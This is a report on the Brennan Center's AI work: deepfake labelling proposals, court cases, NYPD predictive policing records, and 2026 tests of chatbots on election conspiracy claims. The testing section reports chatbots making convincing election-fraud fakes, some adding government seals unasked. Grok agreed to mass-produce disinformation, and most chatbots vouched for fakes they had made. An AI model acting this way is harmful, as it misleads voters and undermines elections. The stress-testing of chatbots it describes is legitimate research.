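# The Brennan Center for Justice on AI, elections, surveillance and democracy

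## What the Brennan Center is and how AI entered its work

The Brennan Center for Justice is an American nonprofit law and policy institute affiliated with New York University School of Law. It works on voting, elections, criminal justice and the limits of government power. Since the mid-2010s, a growing part of its work has concerned artificial intelligence. It first addressed the software police use to forecast crime, and later the fabricated recordings that circulate before elections and the tools federal agencies use to search personal data.

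Family members and former law clerks of Justice William J. Brennan Jr. founded the Center in 1995, five years after he retired from the Supreme Court. Brennan was the leading liberal on the Court for much of his 34 years there. He held that judges should read the Constitution's broad phrases in the light of present conditions, an approach lawyers call the "living constitution". In the notes to its latest audited accounts, *Financial Statements and Report of Independent Certified Public Accountants* (2026), the Center still describes the living constitution as "the genius of American law and politics". In its profile on the donation platform Benevity, *William J Brennan Jr Center for Justice Inc*, it traces its outlook to his belief that the law must revolve around "human dignity". That outlook gives the Center an obvious interest in new technology, since the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable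 searches dates from 1791 and doesn't mention face recognition or phone location data.

The Brennan Center is less closely tied to NYU than its full name, "Brennan Center for Justice at NYU School of Law", might suggest. Its founders also considered Georgetown and Harvard as hosts, and the Center is a separate corporation under New York's nonprofit law. It takes no money from the university, according to its *2025 Annual Report* (2025). But the law school's dean, Troy McKenzie, sits on its board, and the Center reserves some openings for the school's students, such as places in its Public Policy Advocacy Clinic.

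Unlike most academic institutes, the Center campaigns for what its researchers recommend. Its opposition to the SAVE Act, a bill that would in effect require Americans to produce a passport or birth certificate to register to vote, is typical. The Center's researchers estimated that at least 21 million citizens lack ready access to those documents. Its staff then briefed congressional aides, bought targeted advertising and counted more than 50,000 constituent calls and emails to members of Congress. The House passed the bill in 2025, but the Senate did not take it up, and the House passed another version in early 2026. When President Trump tried to impose a similar requirement by executive order in March 2025, the Center and its allies sued on behalf of the League of Women Voters, and that October a federal judge blocked parts of the order. The Center's lawyers also help draft laws, including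 the Bipartisan Campaign Reform Act of 2002, which banned unlimited "soft money" gifts to political parties.

### Money and the board

The Brennan Center spent $57.6 million in the fiscal year that ended in June 2025, up from $50.1 million the year before, and budgeted $66.6 million for the following year. Liberty and National Security, the program behind its surveillance work, cost $3.9 million, or about 7 percent of the total. The center spent more than three times as much on communications. Its accounts don't separately list spending on AI or on Elections and Government, the program that handles election technology. The closest category to that program, Democracy, came to $19.4 million. Law firms donated a further $2.9 million of legal work, nearly all of it to Democracy.

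Federal tax law limits how much a charity may lobby. In 2006 members of the Center's board therefore set up a second organisation, the Brennan Center Strategic Fund, which may lobby beyond those limits. The fund spent only $30,446 in fiscal 2025, so the charity itself does almost all of the Center's advocacy.

Individuals and family foundations supplied 77 percent of the year's $59.6 million in operating support. Institutional foundations and corporations gave 21 percent, and the annual gala brought in the rest. The Brennan Center reports about 40,000 donors and accepts no government funding. Donors of $1 million or more include Arnold Ventures, the Election Trust Initiative and Pivotal. The Ford and Hewlett foundations each gave between $500,000 and $1 million, and JPMorgan Chase and Comcast NBCUniversal each gave between $25,000 and $50,000.

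The board has 27 members, including the Center's president, Michael Waldman, and several are also donors. Its strongest control over the Center is financial. It has set aside $150 million in two reserve funds, and staff need its approval to spend the principal. The reserves equal more than two years of spending, so the Center can sustain a long lawsuit or records request, which matters because agencies often wait out their challengers.

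### The charge of partisanship

Conservative critics regard the Center as a liberal advocacy group with a scholarly manner. InfluenceWatch's *William J. Brennan Center for Justice*, a profile from a project of the conservative Capital Research Center, calls the Center's positions on the courts "left-of-center", citing its support for staggered 18-year terms for Supreme Court justices. The profile also accuses the Center of defending "racial and ethnic preferences" because it supported a race-conscious Seattle school assignment plan that the Supreme Court struck down. InfluenceWatch also objects to the Center's call to overturn *Citizens United*, the 2010 decision that freed corporations and other groups to spend independently on elections, because it regards the decision as a protection of free speech.

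In *Without Proof* (2011), Hans von Spakovsky and Alex Ingram of the Heritage Foundation called the Center's 2006 survey on voter identification dubious, partly because it questioned citizens of voting age without establishing how many were registered or likely to vote. That objection has some force against estimates of how many voters an ID check at the polls would turn away, but less against the Center's later figure on the SAVE Act, because that bill affects people who have not yet registered.

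The Center calls itself nonpartisan, and much of the dispute comes from two meanings of the word. A charity of its type may not support or oppose candidates, and none of the critics' examples involves an endorsement. The Center also works with conservatives and libertarians. The Center and the libertarian Cato Institute jointly filed a brief against the use of the Alien Enemies Act, a wartime law, to deport Venezuelans. The Center also backed the conservative New Civil Liberties Alliance's challenge to President Trump's tariffs, and it worked with the R Street Institute, another group on the right, to organise a committee of police and election officials. Its board includes Peter Keisler, an acting attorney general under George W. Bush, and Vanita Gupta, who held a senior Justice Department post under Joe Biden.

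The Center's claim to be nonpartisan is much harder to defend if it means ideologically neutral. Waldman wrote speeches for Bill Clinton. The Center has published a guide to help litigators counter originalism, the conservative doctrine that the Constitution keeps the meaning it had when adopted, and it devotes much of its annual report to its fight against the Trump administration. In April 2026 Lawrence Norden, who runs its elections work, gave a written statement, *Defending Democracy* (Norden, 2026), to a "Democratic Forum" of the House Homeland Security Committee. In it he described the Center as "an independent, nonpartisan law institute". The alliances with the right are real, but the ones described above concern presidential power and the safety of elections. The Center's program on voting rights, campaign money and the Supreme Court is recognisably liberal, and its publications are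 the work of a capable advocate whose evidence needs checking like any other.

None of the critics' examples concerns AI, on which the parties were at first less clearly divided. Two Democrats, Chuck Schumer and Martin Heinrich, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, hosted the Senate AI forum that Norden addressed in November 2023.

### From surveillance to algorithms

Two groups of lawyers at the Center came to AI from work on other subjects. The earlier group was the Liberty and National Security Program, which examines counterterrorism, intelligence and policing. Faiza Patel, now one of its senior directors, wrote or co-wrote a series of reports on these subjects, listed on the Brennan Center's *Faiza Patel* page: *Rethinking Radicalization* in 2011, a proposal for an inspector general over the New York police in 2012, and *Social Media Monitoring* in 2019. Rachel Levinson-Waldman,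 the program's managing director, wrote *What the Government Does with Americans' Data*, on how federal agencies keep and share information about people they do not suspect of any crime. According to an older biography on GovExec, she was already commenting on predictive policing, the use of past crime data to forecast where crime will occur or who will be involved.

The Brennan Center's work on surveillance led directly to its work on AI. An agency that collects more records than its staff can read will look for software to sort them, so the Center's lawyers, who had been asking what agencies collected, also had to ask how the software produced its results. By 2016 the Center was asking the New York police for records of their predictive policing tools.

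The Center's main concern in this area is algorithmic bias, which means computer errors that affect some groups more than others, often because the system's data reflect earlier unequal treatment. Police record more offences where they patrol more. Software that learns from those records can send officers back to the same streets, where they will record more offences and make the forecast appear correct.

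In 2021 Ángel Díaz and Laura Hecht-Felella, then at the Center, made a similar argument about private companies. Their report, *Double Standards in Social Media Content Moderation*, examined how Facebook, Twitter and YouTube enforced their rules on terrorism, hate speech and harassment. They argued that the platforms policed marginalised communities too hard and protected them too little. Because the rules on terrorist content were broad and enforced largely by automated removal, the companies also removed lawful speech by Muslims and others. The rules on hate speech and harassment were narrower, with exceptions that favoured powerful speakers, and they left many attacks on the same communities online. Automation made the first problem worse because software is poor at judging context and can mistake a news report or a condemnation of violence for support of it. The evidence was mainly the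 companies' written policies and individual cases, since the platforms released little data that outsiders could use to calculate error rates. It makes a good case that the rules were lopsided, but how often the software erred, and against whom, remained unknown.

The program has since hired a specialist, Amos Toh, who is now a senior counsel and manager. According to the Brennan Center's *Amos Toh* page, he was previously the senior AI researcher at Human Rights Watch, where he investigated the harm AI had done to public services and workers. He, Patel and Levinson-Waldman have written much of the Center's work on AI in federal agencies.

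### Generative AI and elections

The Center also came to AI through its work on voting machines. Norden, now vice president of the Elections and Government Program, was the lead author of a 2006 study of electronic voting security. *Lawrence Norden*, a profile on the legal commentary site Just Security, lists AI among his areas of work, along with election security and campaign finance. His group turned to AI in about 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. In *AI Insight Forum*, his November 2023 statement to the senators, Norden (2023) said the work had begun "over a year" earlier.

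The new subject was generative AI, software that produces text, images, audio or video. It can be used to make deepfakes, which are realistic synthetic images, recordings or videos of things that did not happen. Norden pointed to fakes that had already appeared before a Chicago mayoral election and a national election in Slovakia. He also warned of the "liar's dividend", the advantage someone, such as a politician, gains by dismissing a real recording as fake.

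Most of his statement, though, concerned less conspicuous uses. Election offices had for years used machine learning to filter spam, manage lists and make a first comparison of the signatures on mail ballots. A biased or faulty tool can harm a voter if no human catches the mistake, a problem that the elections lawyers' colleagues already knew from policing. Norden was also concerned about private activists. In 2022, groups that believed in election conspiracies had combed through public records and challenged tens of thousands of voter registrations. He argued that with AI, such groups could compare voter rolls with whatever databases they found online and file far more challenges, although amateur matching of this kind is prone to mistaking two people's records for one person's.

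Norden argued that AI adds "speed, scale, scope and sophistication", a phrase he took from the security writer Bruce Schneier, to dangers that already existed. This is easier to defend than a forecast that AI will decide an election. Norden accepted that, because the underlying threats are old, rules about AI deal with only part of them. He also asked Congress to address voter suppression, foreign interference and undisclosed political money.

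By the time of the forum, the Brennan Center had begun publishing *AI and Democracy*, an essay series it curated with Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group on technology and national security. The Brennan Center's *Technology and Elections Experts on AI’s Benefits and Dangers to 2024 Elections* (2023) announced essays on political advertising, fundraising, election administration, voter suppression and disinformation, all focused on the 2024 presidential election. CSET supplied technical knowledge that a law institute lacks, through contributors including Josh Goldstein and Drew Lohn, who work on AI and cybersecurity. The Brennan Center added Edgardo Cortés, a former commissioner of elections in Virginia.

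Norden and Gowri Ramachandran opened the series with an essay on the security of election offices and the companies that supply them. The next essay, by Douglas Kriner, Mekela Panditharatne and Daniel I. Weiner, dealt with a less familiar subject, the messages citizens send to tell officials what they want. Federal agencies must invite and consider public comments before they adopt most regulations. As Norden told the senators, bots sent the Federal Communications Commission millions of comments in 2017 from invented constituents who wanted it to repeal its net neutrality rules. Hundreds of thousands of these comments were nominally unique but shared the same sentence and paragraph structure. Such repetition can help reveal fake comments, but a current language model can avoid it by writing each comment afresh. AI could also help agencies by summarising more comments than their staff could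 read, though Norden wanted accuracy and bias requirements first.

Panditharatne, according to Just Security's *Mekela Panditharatne*, was a lawyer in the elections program who also guided work on technology and democracy. *An Agenda to Strengthen U.S. Democracy in the Age of AI* (Panditharatne, Norden and colleagues, 2025), which Panditharatne led, is the Center's most complete set of legislative proposals on AI and democracy, and is addressed to Congress and the states. By August 2026, when Hendrix interviewed Norden for *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026), the Center's attention had widened from fakes that campaigns and foreign governments might spread to include the chatbots that voters consult.

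## Political deepfakes: the laws it proposed and the chatbots it tested

The Brennan Center wants most political deepfakes to carry labels and only a few to be illegal. Daniel Weiner and Lawrence Norden argued for this approach in a December 2023 paper, and the Center's February 2025 *Agenda* turned it into a list of proposed laws. Since then, the Center has tested whether chatbots spread false claims about elections or produce political deepfakes.

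### Labels for most fakes, a ban for a few

Panditharatne and colleagues propose a disclosure rule for candidates, parties and other political groups that use images, video or audio in advertisements and similar messages. Anyone covered would have to label material they had digitally generated or substantially altered if it would give a reasonable viewer a significantly different understanding of what someone said or did. Because the rule depends on the effect on the viewer, a misleading edit made with ordinary software would need a label, but a colour correction would not.

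Large online platforms would have to note manipulated content in their public files of political ads and use detection tools to find and label some other political material. Campaigns would have to label their chatbots and social media bots as artificial, a proposal that has become more relevant. Bayar (2026) warns in *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters* that a campaign's chatbot may give voters false information or make promises the campaign does not endorse.

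The proposed ban is much narrower and would cover people who knowingly and intentionally spread a deepfake with strong potential to suppress votes during the 60 days before an election. Examples include a fabricated video of an inaccessible polling place, or of election officials turning voters away. An insulting fake of a candidate would remain legal but would need a label.

The Center prefers labels partly because they are more likely to be upheld in court. In *Citizens United*, a decision the Center otherwise opposes, the Supreme Court upheld disclosure requirements for political ads eight to one. Labels also leave the message in circulation, so nobody has to decide in the last week of a campaign which fakes voters may see. But they depend on the honesty of the person who made the fake. A former Florida deputy sheriff working from Russia, for example, was unlikely to label the videos he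 helped make in 2024, including one that falsely accused Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice president, of assault.

Labels do even less about the liar's dividend. In August 2024 Donald Trump falsely claimed that a photograph of the crowd at a Kamala Harris rally in Michigan was AI-made. No disclosure rule would have applied to the photograph, because it was real. Provenance data, which is embedded in a file and records how it was made, is a better remedy because it can help show that a recording is genuine as well as expose a fake. The *Agenda* therefore recommends that federal and state agencies help election offices embed authentication markers in their official material.

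The *Agenda* separately proposes that Congress let federal agencies disregard fake comments on proposed rules, meaning those that bots send or that falsely use another person's name. Agencies would also gather opinion in ways that are harder to fake, such as town halls and surveys of people recruited by home address. The second idea looks more durable because agencies can disregard only the fakes they recognise.

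### What courts and legislatures did

California and Texas passed the first state laws on political deepfakes in 2019. By the end of 2025, at least 28 states had such laws. Most of them require disclosure, as the Center recommends.

California went further in September 2024 and banned a broad class of deceptive election content. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody advertisement with an imitation of Harris's voice, sued. Judge John Mendez blocked the law two weeks later on First Amendment grounds, according to Indicator, a publication on digital deception. He also objected to the labelling rule for parodies, because the required text would have filled the screen in Kohls's advertisement. In August 2025 he struck the law down. He also struck down a companion law on large platforms, holding that it conflicted with Section 230, the federal statute that generally shields platforms from liability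 for what their users post.

Minnesota's law, which makes it a crime to spread certain deepfakes before an election, fared better. In January 2025 a federal judge refused to block it because Kohls's parodies fell outside the law and his fellow challenger, a state legislator, had waited too long to sue. The judge did not decide whether the law violates the First Amendment. Elon Musk's company X brought its own challenge that April.

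Opponents of these laws have a serious case. The Constitution protects a good deal of false speech. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military honours, partly because it feared letting the government decide which falsehoods to punish. That danger is greatest in a campaign, when the officials who enforce a deepfake law may belong to the party that a video mocks. A candidate who wins a court order a week before the vote silences a critic when it matters most, even if an appeals court later reverses the order. Rival candidates and reporters can often expose a fake within hours, without a court. Requiring labels can also do harm, because a parody that has to announce itself may no longer work as parody.

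This argument is persuasive against California's law but weaker against requiring a short notice on a paid advertisement, which already has to name its sponsor. It is weakest against the Center's 60-day ban, because a voter who stays home after seeing a fake video of a closed polling place may learn the truth too late to vote. The Supreme Court remarked in 2018 that states may prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting procedures.

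### Federal agencies and the proposed moratorium

The Federal Election Commission (FEC) declined in September 2024 to write a new rule on deepfakes. It said that an existing ban on candidates fraudulently posing as their opponents applies regardless of the technology used. The ban doesn't cover most of what the Center wants labelled, including fakes of events and fakes made by people outside campaigns.

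The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) did more. In January 2024 thousands of New Hampshire voters received calls that imitated President Biden's voice and urged them not to vote in the primary. The following month the FCC ruled that AI voices count as "artificial" under the robocall law, so calls that use them generally require the recipient's consent. It later fined the consultant responsible $6 million. The FCC also proposed stronger consent rules for AI calls and a requirement that broadcast political ads disclose their use of AI. Brendan Carr, who became FCC chairman in January 2025, had opposed the broadcast proposal. The *Agenda* urged the FCC to finish the consent rules and asked Congress to end an exemption that lets some political robocalls reach landlines without consent.

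With so little federal law in place, the Center opposed a moratorium on state AI laws. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the provision. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and his advisers to draft a national framework to replace them. The order did not suspend any state's deepfake law, because a president cannot repeal state statutes.

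There is a good argument for one national rule. A video posted in Ohio reaches all fifty states, and each may define a deepfake differently, require different wording on the label and start its restrictions on a different date. A national campaign can hire lawyers to sort this out, but a small one may avoid AI or follow the strictest state's law everywhere, which in effect lets that state's legislature regulate political speech for voters who never elected it.

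That is an argument for a federal standard, but the moratorium would have removed the states' rules without setting one. The Center had expected the states to lead, and it addressed its proposals to them as well as to Congress. A federal disclosure rule that overrode both weaker and stronger state rules would be harder for the Center to judge, because it would have to choose between uniformity and the freedom of states to do more.

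### The AI election that did not happen

Norden's 2023 warning that AI would make old dangers worse was more restrained than many others that year. In the *Agenda*, the Center asked whether the fears about 2024 had been overhyped and answered "Yes and no." Campaigns and foreign governments experimented with AI, but it did not transform the election, and the worst cases did not occur. The Center's *Gauging the AI Threat to Free and Fair Elections* adds that no one has identified a direct, measurable effect on any election's outcome.

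The Center maintains that the effects will grow as the technology improves and spreads. This prediction is plausible, but one quiet election cannot refute it. Precautions may have helped in 2024. PolitiFact quoted a researcher who thought attention from officials and the public had mattered. It also noted that Meta required advertisers to disclose AI in political ads and that OpenAI barred campaigns from using its tools. Those promises have since weakened. Norden told Hendrix that he could no longer find the website for the 2024 accord in which technology companies pledged to protect elections from AI, or any recent reports on their progress.

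In August 2024, after Grok, the chatbot on X, gave users false election information, the Brennan Center complained that state legislatures were writing laws almost entirely about deepfakes and neglecting chatbot errors.

### The 2026 tests

Between February and August 2026 the Center tested six popular chatbots for a study called *Does AI Fight or Fuel Election Disinformation?* Norden, one of its seven authors, had expected trouble because chatbots tend to agree with their users. The testers drew on the biographies and social media posts of election deniers, and posed as people who found the conspiracy theories convincing. They raised familiar claims about rigged voting machines, mass fraud and noncitizen voting, then pressed the chatbots when they disagreed.

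All six chatbots rejected every conspiracy theory. They often praised the user's patriotism or sympathised with the suspicion before presenting the evidence. Norden believes this gentler approach is more persuasive.

The details were less reliable. One response in three contained a factual error, one in three had a broken link or misleading citation, and half had at least one of these faults. Some of the mistakes were quite small. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) gives the example of an answer from Anthropic's Claude, which correctly explained why bribing one election worker could not rig an election but wrongly added that ballots are counted only when party observers are present. Many of the broken links led to government pages that the Trump administration had removed. The citation figure therefore partly reflects those removals,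 although a chatbot that cites a missing page has still failed to check it.

The results for images, audio and video were much worse. Every tool the Center tested produced convincing fakes. These included a person stuffing mail ballots into a drop box, a federal memo reporting millions of ineligible voters, and a raid on a voter registration drive. Some tools added government seals or real officials without being asked. Most chatbots refused to help produce such material in bulk, but Grok agreed, noting in one reply that election disinformation was not on its list of forbidden activities.

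The testers then showed the fakes to the chatbots and asked whether they were real. Most chatbots answered wrongly, even about images they had made, and some credited a fake to a real photographer or linked it to a real event. A voter who checks a suspicious picture this way could become more confident that it is genuine.

California's AI Transparency Act, which took effect on August 2, 2026, should make this easier. It requires companies to embed provenance data in the images their tools generate and to offer the public free detection tools, but it does not require one company's data to be readable by another's tools. In August, Norden said that Google's Gemini was the only chatbot that had consulted the data and improved, and that it now said so when the data was inconclusive. Ahmed (2026) reported in *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* that most chatbots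 were still not looking for the data.

In October the Center reran its spring tests on six image generators. Ahmed and Doyle (2026) reported in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* that only OpenAI had made real improvements. ChatGPT now answered requests for election fraud images with cartoons, and OpenAI had fixed an inconsistency between its faster and slower versions. Google had regressed. Gemini's images were more realistic than in the spring and no longer carried a visible watermark, though an invisible one remained, according to EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026). Meta AI produced a fake executive order restricting mail voting, which it had refused to make in April, but garbled some of the text. The other three generators changed little.

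OpenAI's improvement may not extend beyond the kind of request the Center made. Later that month NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, found that OpenAI's new image generator produced false images about midterm candidates in 80 percent of tests (*Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox*, 2026). The Center had asked for fake evidence of election fraud, and a company can block such requests without blocking false images about individual candidates.

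The Center's image tests show what the tools will produce for someone determined to deceive, but not how often people make such requests, how many voters see the images or whether anyone believes them.

### How the results compare with other tests

A study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a nonprofit that studies extremism and disinformation, confirms the Center's good news about conspiracy theories. For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni 2026), ISD tested six models in June 2026 and collected 2,400 answers to questions about ten states, half in English and half in Spanish. A quarter of the questions contained false or misleading claims. In English, no model endorsed these claims more than 4 percent of the time, although Meta's model gave an ambiguous or hedged answer to 22 percent of them.

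The chatbots did worse in a July test by NPR and NewsGuard, which used newer falsehoods. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), researchers asked six chatbots 30 questions about 15 false stories that Russia, China and Iran had spread since December 2025. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time.

Part of the difference comes from scoring. NPR counted an answer as a success only if it challenged the falsehood at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion, so an answer that repeated a false story and added a caveat six paragraphs later failed. The age of the claims probably matters too. Fact-checkers have been answering stories about rigged voting machines for years, and a chatbot can find their work. Morgan Wack, a researcher NPR interviewed, has found that AI tools make more mistakes where reliable sources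 are scarce. The Center's perfect result is therefore weak evidence of how chatbots would handle a rumour that first appears on election night. Norden replies that new election rumours nearly always repeat old themes.

NPR also found that the chatbots challenged falsehoods more often than ordinary search engines did. The AI summaries above search results did worse than the search engines. Google disputed the method, arguing that such questions are rare and that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context.

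The chatbots made more troubling errors on ordinary questions about how to vote. In ISD's English tests, 71 percent of answers were accurate and complete, 16 percent left out something useful, and 12 percent were outdated or wrong. Meta's model twice gave the wrong date for Election Day. In Spanish, only 55 percent of answers were accurate and complete, and every model did worse than in English.

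These figures probably overstate the national error rate, because de la Fuente and colleagues chose states with changing rules or a history of controversy. They asked each question only once, and they accessed five of the six models through developer interfaces (APIs) rather than the apps voters use.

Still, a later test found a similar gap between companies. OpenAI's model answered 89 percent of ISD's English questions accurately and completely, and Anthropic's answered 64 percent. In October the consultancy Dewey Square Group tested seven chatbots for a nonprofit and found that ChatGPT gave wrong or outdated voting information one time in ten and Claude one time in three. Across all seven, 13.9 percent of answers were outdated or inaccurate and 5.9 percent contained errors that could mislead a voter, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before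 Midterms* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

The Center's figure of one factual error in every three responses is close to that of a broader test by Forum AI, which found at least one error in nearly 36 percent of chatbots' answers about elections, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). The two tests asked different questions, so their results are only roughly comparable.

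### Election offices and the 2026 midterms

Election offices are the best source for the facts that chatbots get wrong, and many now use AI themselves. The *Agenda* proposes that federal and state agencies write standards for how these offices use AI and set up a system for reporting harm. It would require audits of high-risk tools, including those that flag possibly ineligible voters, verify identity or tell people where to vote. Staff would review AI-assisted decisions, and offices would monitor error rates and test for bias in software that compares signatures on mail ballots.

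To prepare for AI-aided attacks, the Center recommends replacing old equipment, training staff and creating teams of "cyber navigators", specialists who help local offices with security. It also wants federal oversight of the companies that supply election systems. These measures would help against ordinary hackers too, so they are worth having even if the Center has overestimated the danger from AI.

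The *Agenda* gave a leading role to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal agency that had helped election offices since Russia tried to break into election systems in 2016. The Trump administration began withdrawing that help within weeks of the report. In early 2025 CISA stopped funding the centre that election offices used to share information about threats. By August 2026, Norden told Hendrix, officials had also lost CISA's training and free security services, and many of the people they trusted there had left or been fired. He doubted that restoring the money would be enough, since many officials would now refuse federal help. States have replaced some of the lost federal help, and nearly every vote in the country now has a paper record that officials can check independently of the machines.

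The November 2026 midterms provided some early evidence. In October, OpenAI reported that it had stopped Iranian operatives who used ChatGPT to write almost 100 fake news stories under the names of seven invented reporters. On October 20, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for Senate, of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* links the video to Russia and reports that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its falsehoods. The Center had tested chatbots on old conspiracy theories, so its results could not show how they would handle a new and specific claim like this one.

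Domestic partisans found a similar weakness in chatbots. When NPR asked ChatGPT about competitive House races, about half its answers cited a network of websites that posed as local news and promoted Democratic candidates. One site had published 16 stories, all about the same candidate, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News That Promote Democratic House Candidates* (2026). NPR could not find out who ran the sites. A disclosure rule for deepfakes would not cover them, because they could mislead readers about the source of the stories without fabricating an image.

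By October 26, NewsGuard had counted 432 appearances of 32 false claims about the midterms, but it did not establish how many involved AI. None of these counts measures an effect on votes. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026), published after the election, reported that researchers who met just before the election wanted more money and expertise for election offices, and closer coordination between those offices and AI companies. The Center had no contact with the major AI companies about its study until the day it published the results. Norden said the companies that had replied were willing to talk.

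## Police use of AI: the New York records lawsuit and disclosure law

Outsiders can't use police software, so the Brennan Center couldn't test it the way it could test publicly available election chatbots. Its work on policing has instead depended on pressing the New York City Police Department (NYPD) for information. The Center first sued for records, then backed a city law that requires the police to publish their rules for surveillance technology.

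### How police software forecasts crime

Place-based predictive policing uses records of the type, place and time of past crimes. Software divides a map into small squares and scores each one, usually giving extra weight to recent crimes nearby because offences such as burglary tend to cluster. Before a shift, commanders see the highest-scoring squares and can send patrols there.

New York's system forecasts places, but some police forces score people. *Fighting Pre-Crime?* (2026), a law journal article, describes officers who acted on such a score by visiting a boy's home, sometimes several times a day, until his family moved away. The main danger of New York's system is less direct.

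Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 100 offences a month, but police patrol the first more heavily and record 60 offences there, against 40 in the second. The software rates the first as more dangerous, so more officers go there and notice ten offences they would otherwise have missed, raising its recorded total to 70. The forecast appears correct and the next one will be more lopsided, although the two neighbourhoods still have the same amount of crime.

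The strength of this loop depends on how police learn about a crime. Victims report many burglaries and car thefts whether or not an officer is nearby, but police find most drug offences by looking for them. In 2016 Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran a published version of an algorithm from PredPol, a leading vendor, on drug records from Oakland, California. The algorithm would have sent police to Black residents about twice as often as to white residents, although surveys suggested the two groups used drugs at similar rates.

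### The suit over predictive policing

On June 14, 2016, the Brennan Center used New York's Freedom of Information Law (FOIL), which lets anyone request government records, to ask the NYPD for its records on predictive policing. It suspected the police were using software from Palantir, a data analysis company. According to the Center, the city had paid Palantir more than $2.5 million since 2012, and the company offered a forecasting feature. On June 27 the police estimated their review would take about 90 days. Two days later they refused the whole request, and in August they rejected an appeal.

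The Center sued in December 2016. In April 2017 the police revealed that they did not use Palantir's product for forecasting. Evan Levine, their assistant commissioner for data analytics, had written a program with colleagues. The department had also tested products from Azavea, Keystats and PredPol but adopted none. The police released some vendor agreements and heavily redacted emails but withheld the test results and Levine's notes.

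In its *Verified Answer* (2017), the NYPD argued that anyone who knew the code, or the weight it gave each variable, could use public databases to reproduce the forecasts. It said criminals could then avoid the squares where police expected them, and people who wanted to harm officers would know where to find them. The department also argued that the test results were trade secrets, and that vendors would stop offering trials if a poor score might become public.

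Judge Barbara Jaffe rejected most of the police department's arguments in December 2017. She wrote that the vendors' confidentiality agreements did not prove that disclosure would cause the vendors "substantial injury", according to The Intercept's *Transparency Advocates Win Release of NYPD “Predictive Policing” Documents*. She also found that the police had offered no expert evidence that releasing old forecasts or Levine's notes would endanger their computers. She ordered the department to hand over both, but exempted forecasts from the latest six months and let it redact details such as server locations.

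The police's strongest argument was against releasing the code, but the Center had already dropped that request. A six-month delay seems to reasonably address the concern about ambushes, though some streets stay dangerous for years and an old forecast could still help someone guess a current one. Both sides asked Jaffe to reconsider, without success. The police began releasing the records in November 2018 and finished in April 2019, almost three years after the request. The Center received about 2,600 pages.

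### What the records revealed

The trial of the three vendors was a poor basis for ranking their products because it was short and full of problems. The Brennan Center for Justice's *NYPD Predictive Policing Timeline* describes the trial using emails and internal documents. Each company had to pick five squares, 300 feet on a side, for every precinct, shift and category of crime. Keystats complained that it had received files it could not open and no code for shootings. PredPol submitted forecasts with missing entries and objected to the fixed grid, which forced it to make predictions for squares where crime was very unlikely. The police refused to change the grid because they wanted to judge all the companies equally. PredPol quit after less than three weeks, and the trial ended on June 6, 2016, 39 days after the start date in the department's presentation.

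The records also showed that Azavea asked for the locations of methadone clinics, pawn shops, mental health facilities, laundries, schools and subway entrances, which the software might use. These locations may help predict crime, but several are also signs of a poor neighbourhood. A forecast that relies on such locations can correlate closely with race even if it leaves race out.

Less is known about the department's own program, and its age is uncertain. The Center's summary of the records suggests that the police developed it after the 2016 trial. But the Center's timeline dates the department's first forecasting algorithms to 2013, and the police told the court that they had used the current program since 2015. The police were therefore probably using the trial to compare the vendors' products with a system they already had.

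The police found no audit of the program. The only policy they produced was the 2009 privacy guidelines for the Domain Awareness System, which links the city's police cameras, licence plate readers and databases. Rachel Levinson-Waldman, who had filed the request, told The Intercept that the system "has nothing to do with predictive policing".

At the end of the case, an NYPD official swore that the program does not "store, maintain, or recreate past output predictions", so the department could not supply most of the forecasts that Jaffe had ordered it to release. Without them, outsiders could not check which neighbourhoods the program had flagged most or how often crimes followed its forecasts. The suit established that the department had not audited the program itself and, for the most part, could not do so afterwards.

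### Whether forecasts reduce crime

Trials in other cities give the police some support. In a Los Angeles study published in 2015, George Mohler and colleagues, including two founders of PredPol, compared patrols guided by forecasting software with patrols guided by human analysts. The software-guided patrols reduced crime by an average of 7.4 percent, while the analyst-guided patrols had no statistically significant effect. A 2014 RAND evaluation of a different forecasting program in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no significant reduction in property crime, partly because commanders used the forecasts inconsistently.

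Jerry Ratcliffe and colleagues tested Azavea's HunchLab in Philadelphia. Property crime fell by about 31 percent in squares that received marked police cars, but each square had so few crimes that the result was not statistically significant. Unmarked cars brought no clear benefit. Visible patrols in well-chosen places may well deter some crime, but it is much less clear that software chooses those places better than a competent analyst with a map. None of these trials tested New York's program.

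The evidence on bias is also mixed. In a 2018 follow-up to the Los Angeles trial, Jeffrey Brantingham and colleagues found no significant difference in the racial makeup of arrests between software-guided and analyst-guided patrols. This counts against the idea that the software made policing more biased, but it isn't evidence against the feedback loop, because the analysts also worked from police records. *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, attributes the closure of prominent systems in Chicago and Los Angeles to limited effectiveness and demonstrated bias, though the Los Angeles police chief attributed the closure there to the budget.

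### The POST Act

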